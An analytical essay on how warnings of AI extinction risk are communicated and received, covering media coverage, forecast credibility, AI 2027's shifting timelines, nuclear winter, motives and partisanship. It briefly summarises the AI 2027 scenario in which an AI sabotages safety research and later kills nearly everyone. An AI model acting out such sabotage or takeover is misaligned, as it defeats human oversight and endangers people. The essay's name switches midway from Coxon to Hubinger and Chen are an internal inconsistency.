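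Speakers add some of the drama themselves. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reported Coxon's remark that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, so it was fair for Comic Sands to mention the film. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026) reproduced a CNN clip in which he spoke of companies "compelled to race toward building a deadly technology", and complained that broadcasters were treating a "random guy" as an expert. But he also told CNN that present AI does not threaten civilisation, and the celebrity news site TMZ opened its report with this reassurance.

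Even an accurate report can mislead people who aren't used to probabilities. Axios points out that inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has built. People outside hear it as a safety alarm.

### Separating what a speaker knows from what he guesses

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the AI industry for years, objected to the coverage in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote on 10 September that some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculative, that Coxon was in a position to speak to only part of it, and that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between these. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and could testify to what many people there believed, but this didn't make him, or them, an authority on how a superintelligent machine would kill everybody or on how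 wars work.

TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported that Coxon himself believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade unless governments regulated it, although his statement was about his colleagues' beliefs. He may well believe that too, since he gave up his career over the danger. But if AI has killed nobody by 2031, the forecast TMZ attributed to him will look much worse than his actual statement, which will still have been true.

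Marcus's headline has the opposite fault. In it he denies that AI "is going to" kill all humans by 2030, but his first sentence reports Coxon as saying only that humanity *might* not be here in five years. A reader could agree with the headline and still think there is a 10% risk of extinction by then.

The size of the coverage isn't evidence that the warning is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the reach of Coxon's thread with that of earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike, who had been much more senior than Coxon, wrote a nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, but it had only 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing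 it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, but people who believe a warning mainly because they heard it everywhere may stop believing it when the coverage stops.

### What a failed forecast costs

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether the public hears that an event has a 10% chance of happening or that it will happen. Suppose a listener thinks a source is as likely to be reliable as not. If it is reliable, the event happens in the stated period with the stated probability. If it is unreliable, the event won't happen.

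Suppose 200 such sources, 100 of them reliable, each forecast a 10% chance of a disaster. The disaster happens for 10 of the reliable sources and none of the unreliable ones. A listener who sees no disaster is therefore hearing from one of the remaining 190 sources, of which 90 are reliable, so the listener's trust in the source falls from 50% to about 47%.

If each source had instead forecast a 90% chance, only 10 of the reliable ones would see nothing happen, alongside the 100 unreliable ones. Trust would fall to 10 in 110, or about 9%. For a forecast with probability *p*, the listener's trust after a quiet period is (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*):

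| Stated chance | Trust if nothing happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

Hubinger said "more than 10%", so ten years without a catastrophe should reduce trust in him only a little. But someone who knows only a headline that AI *will* kill everyone may take it as a forecast of 90% or more. When nothing happens, Hubinger loses most of that person's trust because of a claim he never made. Chen's headline also gave the wrong date, so anyone who believed it will judge the forecast at the end of 2030, nearly six years before Hubinger's period ends.

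Small losses of trust also add up. If an advocate forecasts a separate 10% chance of disaster every year for ten years and no disaster occurs, the advocate ends up with 26% of the listener's trust, even though each forecast was modest.

An ordinary forecaster can regain trust when a predicted event happens. If someone gives a flood a 10% chance and it comes, a listener's trust could rise from 50% to 100%, and the small chance of that large gain exactly balances the large chance of a small loss if no flood comes. Someone who forecasts extinction can't regain trust this way, because nobody would be left to see that the forecast was right. The advocate's credibility can therefore only fall, however good the forecast was. (A permanent loss of human power would leave an audience, but by then the advice would be useless.) A warning that works can also reduce the advocate's credibility, because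 if governments stop companies from building dangerous AI and everyone survives, many people will conclude that there was never any danger.

Real listeners don't calculate like this, and the evidence on false alarms is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) estimated that American tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) surveyed people in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether they left the next time. They had many other things to consider, such as traffic and their own judgement of the storm.

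In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and decide better. This supports stating a probability in warnings, though the result may not carry over fully to extinction, because people can't learn what its probability means from repeated experience as they can with a 30% chance of frost.

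Past warnings can count against new ones. In *Some of All Fears*, the columnist Andrew Sharp (2026) responded to Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Sharp recalled that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI had thought GPT-2, a weak model by present standards, too dangerous to release. Amodei had also warned in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. Sharp advised treating AI's leading developers as fringe activists who are "sometimes right but often wrong".

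Neither of Sharp's examples is a failed forecast of extinction. OpenAI delayed GPT-2's full release for some months as a precaution, and Amodei gave a timeframe of one to five years for his warning about jobs. But Sharp can fairly say that the people sounding the alarm have done so before over something harmless. He also calls their fears "vague and unfalsifiable", which is a fair description of some of them. Amodei's warning about the internet has a date but no probability. If nothing has happened by September 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that it *could* happen.

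An advocate can partly solve this problem by forecasting what should happen before the catastrophe. If AI is heading towards superintelligence, for example, it should first take over most programming, and the public can check whether it does. Each forecast that comes true gives doubtful listeners a reason to take the rest seriously, while an advocate whose forecasts fail has reason to reconsider.

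### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The most ambitious attempt at this is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence within about a year. China steals one of the company's models, which intensifies the race. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company continues at full speed, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down a little and the AI stays under control, partly through luck.

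The authors put the story on its own website with a panel of forecasts beside the text and long supplements on their methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who led the project, already had a good record. In 2021 he had published a story about the years up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* remarked that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging, so he is not a neutral judge.)

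Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained why it was written as a story in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that many people talked about an AI takeover, but hardly anyone had worked out in detail how it would happen. He also thought a scenario would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument and that people would be more likely to finish it. Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and millions more later watched 80,000 Hours' video about it. The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025.

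Adding details to a story about the future makes it feel more likely, but it actually becomes less likely because each detail is another thing that could turn out differently. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He and his co-authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem more confident than they were.

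Their title worked against that caution. When they started writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning he thought AGI was as likely to arrive before that date as after it. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Most of the team still thought the most likely year was 2027 or close to it. A person could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI would probably come later, with most of the remaining probability spread over the 2030s. Many readers presumably took the year in the title as the prediction. By the standard used here, the title was mildly sensational, because it made the danger look more imminent than the team thought it was.

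AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows changes in the two men's median forecasts for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of roughly 18 months that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
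|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The press noticed when the forecast dates moved later. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* used almost the same words. The verb "delay" implies that Kokotajlo controlled the timeline. The Irish Examiner's article was better than its headline, because it mentioned that 2027 had been only a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected a longer wait. But it also compared 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, which suggested a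 shift of seven years, although Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three.

The AI Futures Project complained about reports in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change, and attributed to Kokotajlo a result that came from Lifland's settings in the group's forecasting model. Some implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. The group was partly to blame for the confusion. It admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and it changed the default settings on its website.

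The reports also treated the revision as a failed prediction, a year before 2027 began. Good forecasters change their forecasts when new evidence arrives. But over a longer period, both men's forecasts had moved a long way toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median had been about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's had been 2060 in 2021.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), from a small news site, reported the change accurately,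 but the change seems to have received much less coverage than the earlier delay. Someone who followed the subject only in larger newspapers could easily believe that Kokotajlo was still backing away from his warning.

Specific predictions did win over at least one doubter. The forecasting company FutureSearch was the most sceptical contributor to the original timeline forecast, expecting superhuman coders only in 2032. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters recalls finding the scenario far-fetched, but a year later he thought many details looked "scarily close" to reality. In the story, for instance, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported the same of its Mythos model. He moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031, a small change for someone so struck by the parallels. He also warned that he couldn't measure how many details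 of a story were right, which makes it easy to remember the correct ones and overlook the rest.

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the story, and moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again. It rated the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The section on the middle of the year was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects as the story imagined. The largest error was about how much attention the public would give AI. The authors were grading their own work and had some freedom in choosing what to measure, so an outsider's score would be more convincing. Even so, few advocates have given the public this much to check.

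The authors also now say that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. This is reasonable, since they can't easily predict what governments will do. But if a law slows the companies, the dates will pass without the predicted events, and the authors will have to explain a condition that most of their readers never heard about.

### Whether advocacy itself lowers trust

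Some scientists fear that asking for any policy will make people trust them less. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested this on 1,235 Americans. Each participant read one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson. He either described a recent finding, explained the risks of climate change, set out the pros and cons of different policies, called for action in general, asked for limits on emissions from coal power stations, or asked for more nuclear power stations.

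People found Wilson about equally credible in five of the six versions. Campaigning lowered his credibility only when he asked for more nuclear power, and none of the versions reduced trust in climate scientists as a group. The coal version was just as specific as the nuclear one, so being specific can't have been the whole problem. Perhaps people disliked nuclear power, or didn't expect a climate scientist to ask for it.

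Later work mostly agrees that the public accepts scientists who speak up. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society Across 68 Countries*, surveyed nearly 72,000 people and found that most wanted scientists to take part in public life and policymaking. But partisanship is riskier. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed Americans profiles of fictional academics and found that those with more strongly partisan posts seemed less credible.

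If these results carry over to AI, a researcher can call for safety tests with little risk of losing trust, but takes a bigger risk by asking governments to be ready to bomb data centres. The experiment removes one reason for scientists to stay silent, but it doesn't show how much credibility they would lose by being wrong in public. Wilson never made a prediction that failed, and no newspaper changed his "could" to "will". The experiment also tested a single post, whereas the public has been hearing from some AI advocates for years.

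### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

The astronomer Carl Sagan faced a similar choice in 1983. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block out the sun and freeze the land for months, an effect they called nuclear winter. Sagan, already famous for the television series *Cosmos*, described it that October in *Parade*, a US Sunday newspaper magazine. The scientific paper, *Nuclear Winter* by Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), did not appear in *Science* until December 23. In the same issue, Sagan and a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

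The scientists had used a simple model of the atmosphere, with no geography and no oceans to keep the land warm. They acknowledged these limits in the paper, but the public mostly remembered the frozen, dark planet. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. They thought extinction was extremely unlikely, but that a nuclear war could still cause famine far from the fighting. People who already disliked Sagan's politics could now say he had exaggerated.

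In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt the climate and damage harvests in South Asia. The wells burned for months and darkened the sky over the Gulf, but most of the smoke stayed low and Asia's harvests were not damaged. Sagan later listed the prediction among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*. Critics still cite the oil fires as proof that nuclear winter was a myth, although burning oil wells are a poor test of what would happen if whole cities burned. An intermediate prediction helps an advocate only if it tests the larger claim, and Sagan tied his reputation to one that tested it only loosely.

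His publicity may still have done some good. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 and signed treaties that cut its nuclear arsenal, said in 2000 that models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons to want fewer weapons, so it's hard to know how much difference the models made.

The science of nuclear winter remains unsettled. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear Winter Revisited with a Modern Climate Model and Current Nuclear Arsenals*, again found catastrophic cooling after a large war and estimated that it would last for years, longer than Sagan's group had thought. Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the upper atmosphere to affect the climate much. Sagan, who died in 1996, before the newer models existed, may therefore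 have been closer to the truth than he seemed in 1991.

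## Suspicion of motives and the charge of distraction

A failed forecast makes people doubt a speaker's competence, but they can doubt the speaker's honesty even when the forecast is careful. In autumn 2026, many commentators accused the people warning of extinction of advertising AI, of helping large companies get laws that would shut out smaller ones, and of drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Karl Bode, a journalist who covers technology companies, made all three accusations in one passage of *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026). But they are separate arguments, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

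### Extinction as a sales pitch

A machine that could kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily capable. Customers and investors pay for capability, so a company that warns of extinction is also telling them that its product is powerful. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking towards trillion-dollar stock-market listings.

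If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence of danger, and listeners need to ask somebody else. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks the risks and the profits can both be real.

His claim is therefore about the effect of the warnings, and he offers little evidence that they sell anything. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. When companies pay to choose their message, they apparently prefer to promise help with a small business. Investors may respond to different messages, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in investment. Funding for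 generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT had just come out, which more simply explains both the money and the worry. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction.)

Dario Amodei also passed up a very good opportunity to advertise Anthropic with a warning about extinction. In September, when the company was about two months from selling shares to the public, the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei changed the subject to which company Jacob Coxon had been criticising. The nearest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares meant this as a criticism, but it also counts against the theory that such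 warnings are advertising.

*With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) says the company's filing for that sale did warn that AI might end the world. But companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the filing is poor evidence of salesmanship.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a subtler accusation. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news coverage constructs expertise. Ball and Bender are right that journalists should have asked more questions. But the standfirst of Ball's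 article calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself", and the history he gives suggests otherwise, since it includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI.

### Rules that only large companies can meet

*Regulatory capture* happens when regulation serves the companies it was supposed to control. In this version of the accusation, frightened politicians pass demanding safety rules that cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Suppose every developer of a capable model has to spend $20 million a year on audits. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends a thousandth of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million has to close. The large company might welcome the rule even if the audits made nobody safer.

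Bode expects many such "protectionist" laws in 2027. The premise about costs is sound, and companies do lobby for rules that suit them. But when people support a rule that binds every company, as AI company employees did in the appeal they signed in July 2026, their support is weak evidence of their motives.

It is more useful to look at whom a rule covers. California's SB 1047 concentrated on the largest models, so it would have mostly burdened the companies that regulatory capture is supposed to help. Swoboda and colleagues recount that the governor vetoed it partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, and that he complained it overlooked smaller models. A licence for anyone who trains or shares a model, including volunteers who publish one free of charge, would fit the accusation much better. A pause could help or hurt the leading companies, since it stops their work but may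 also preserve their lead. They would have little reason to want the decades-long halt that MIRI proposes.

Some people who distrust AI companies still want strict rules. Evan Greer directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which has campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and war. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she said that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to write rules that don't entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models.

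Greer doesn't explain why people should believe untrustworthy billionaires on this one point. One possible reason is that a company usually has more to lose than to gain by admitting that its product could kill people. Serazio would dispute this, which is why testimony from people outside the companies matters so much.

### What sincerity can prove

Alexander's October 2026 essay relies heavily on AI researchers with no company affiliation, who he points out are just as worried as those at the companies. Of the three Turing Award winners, the only one who isn't worried is LeCun, who runs an AI company. If the warnings were a corporate plot, one would expect the opposite pattern.

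He also shows that some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an "arms race" in which companies neglect safety, and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money. Amodei's 2026 call for a slowdown was close to an idea he had supported nine years earlier, when at least one colleague seemed to see no commercial use for it.

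This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell shares. But Alexander goes too far when he calls all the accusations "clearly false", because he has answered only the ones about motives. A sincere warning about extinction can still benefit the speaker's employer, because it may attract recruits and customers who prefer a careful company.

The history of other industries gives some support to Alexander's third argument, that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products. A company that tries to avoid regulation by frightening the public is also likely to face more regulation as a result.

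Experts who are financially independent of AI companies may still have learned what they know from the same few people. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* describes a report on AI risk from RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US government. The writer found the report's policy advice sensible, but its footnotes overwhelmingly cited Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and institutes associated with them. The writer distrusted these people's values and reasoning but didn't know whom to trust instead.

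Ten reports that rely on the same few books don't count as ten independent confirmations of an idea, though citing the people who developed it is normal and doesn't make it wrong. Evidence that outsiders can check, such as an AI system's behaviour in a published test, helps more here than another expert saying they are worried.

### The case that extinction distracts

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru made this accusation in June 2023. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she saw talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who had invested heavily in AI companies. A *Nature* editorial that month told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and Bender and Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American*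 for focusing on real harm instead.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of apocalypse distract them. The paper also asks whose lives people have in mind when they rank extinction as the top AI risk, since misinformation was already doing damage in Kenya and elsewhere before chatbots made it cheaper to produce.

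People in the industry have also found the argument useful. Meta, at least, did not seem to think it needed the public to worry about extinction. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at the company, said that AI's existing problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

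Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. A 2023 analysis found that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, had held steady or grown. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction, so money spent on one problem may not help with the other.

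Their examples make a large distraction less likely, but they are few and mostly from 2023 and 2024. They also can't rule out that funding for AI ethics would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction happens in individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

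Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how ratings changed among people who read about existential threats.

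| Rating | Experiment | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harms | February | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | Yes |
| | June | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | Yes |
| | June | +0.31 on a 1–10 scale | No |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | February | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | Yes |
| | June | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale | No |
| | June | +0.14 on a 1–10 scale | No |
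| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | No |
| | June | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | Narrowly missed |
| | June | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, which they had registered before collecting their data. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance.

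If worry about extinction crowded out other worries, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven changes were increases, though most were too small or uncertain to mean much. The fall in May is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Based on the June figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points out of ten is unlikely. Whatever they had read, people in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

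The article's title is slightly stronger than these results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more accurately that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Their experiments are still strong evidence against the simple idea that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias or jobs.

However, a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten without choosing between them, whereas editors, parliamentary committees and foundations have to divide limited front-page space, hearing time and money. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from seeing years of coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

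The more careful critics worry about institutions. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but argues that superintelligence gets too much of it, and that this weakens the governance of AI. Researchers could test this by counting news stories, hearings and grants about, say, biased hiring software before and after September 2026, though they would also need to estimate what the numbers would have been without Coxon. Voters, at least, do not seem to have been distracted for long, since many restricted data centres that November.

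### Money, careers and effective altruism

A person has a conflict of interest if they have a private reason to judge a question one way, whether or not it sways them. Many of the advocates' conflicts of interest involve *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. Some of its members concluded years ago that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money and careers.

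Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that journalists rarely mention who pays for the warnings. It names the movement's largest funders as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, now a convicted criminal. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. According to Compact's *misanthropic altruism*, six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025, though that total doesn't separate AI from other causes.

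The same circle has close ties to the companies. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an internet forum where Yudkowsky developed many of his ideas. In 2024 Habryka wrote that the forum had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, credits Yudkowsky for his own decision to work on artificial general intelligence.

People also move between AI safety funders and AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains at length why he left Moskovitz's foundation, a major funder of AI safety, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He had worked at the foundation since 2019 and came to lead a team studying how much was at stake in advanced AI. He was open about the move, but he also showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

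Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Shultz writes that the company now employs many new millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. Torres (2026) had predicted, in the very hostile *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, that the listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. If staff give some of that money to groups that evaluate or criticise AI companies, those groups will have a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high.

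This conflict can lead people to play down the danger as well as exaggerate it. If an Anthropic employee expects a compulsory pause to halve the value of her $5 million of shares, she has a financial reason to doubt that a pause is necessary. A campaigner whose donors fear extinction has a reason to believe that it is.

Critics from inside the safety field worry mostly about people like the employee. On the day of the listing, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wanted humanists to take the lead. Soares published his criticism of Anthropic the same day. Leaders of AI companies say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares was unsure whether this argument could justify building something that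 threatens everyone, especially for billions of dollars. But he thought anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic was not doing so.

Outside critics often make nearly the opposite complaint, that these networks spread fear. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has also attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) alleges that Coxon belonged to an organised group before he joined either company, and that the group helped him time his resignation for publicity. Goertzel has an interest here too, because he has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, and even he thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

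Coxon reportedly left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. Bode says Coxon had already made a small fortune, which could also be true, since he had worked at OpenAI before his four months at Anthropic. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right. If friends helped him publicise the warning, that doesn't make it false.

Advocates can't remove all these ties, because few people understand frontier AI without having worked with those who build it. But they can disclose their funders, shares and former employers before a journalist does. Freethink suggests that reporters should routinely ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. Reporters should ask the same questions of people who say there is nothing to worry about.

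### What the public makes of the leaders

Most Americans don't seem to believe the advertising theory. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents in the POLITICO poll of September 2026 thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. The other 74% didn't necessarily think the leaders believed their own warnings, since some may have had no opinion or suspected another motive.

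It also doesn't mean that people trust them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll released two weeks later, 45% of Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies not at all, 29% not much, and only 3% a lot. If both polls had questioned the same people, at least 48% would have distrusted the leaders without dismissing their warnings as a stunt, which is close to Greer's position.

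## Party division and organised opposition

People who trust neither AI executives nor their critics can still look to politicians and commentators they like for an opinion. Political scientists call this taking cues, and it is a sensible shortcut on a subject that few people have studied. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports that when people were given three explanations of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% chose the right one, prediction. Random guessing would have got about 33%.

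The first well-known champions and opponents of a cause matter a great deal, because voters can use them to choose a side. Suppose a conservative voter first hears about superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders, and then hears President Trump call the danger a hoax. She can guess which side she is on without any opinion about alignment. If she had first heard about it from a Republican such as Senator Josh Hawley, she might have guessed differently. Once many voters have chosen sides this way, a politician who takes the other side risks annoying his own supporters.

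Climate change became partisan in the United States even though George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in 1988 to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Some people blame the later prominence of Al Gore, a Democrat, but fossil fuel companies were also campaigning against climate laws. Voters don't always follow their leaders. Some of Trump's supporters booed him in 2021 when he recommended COVID vaccines.

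Advocates fear a party split because the measures they want would need support from both parties to pass or to last. The US Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds majority, and most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to get past a filibuster. A president can act alone, but the next can reverse the decision, as Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. A law on safety testing might survive a change of government, but the halt that MIRI wants could last for decades, so presidents of both parties would have to keep to it.

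### Liberals grew more worried

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share of liberals had risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%.

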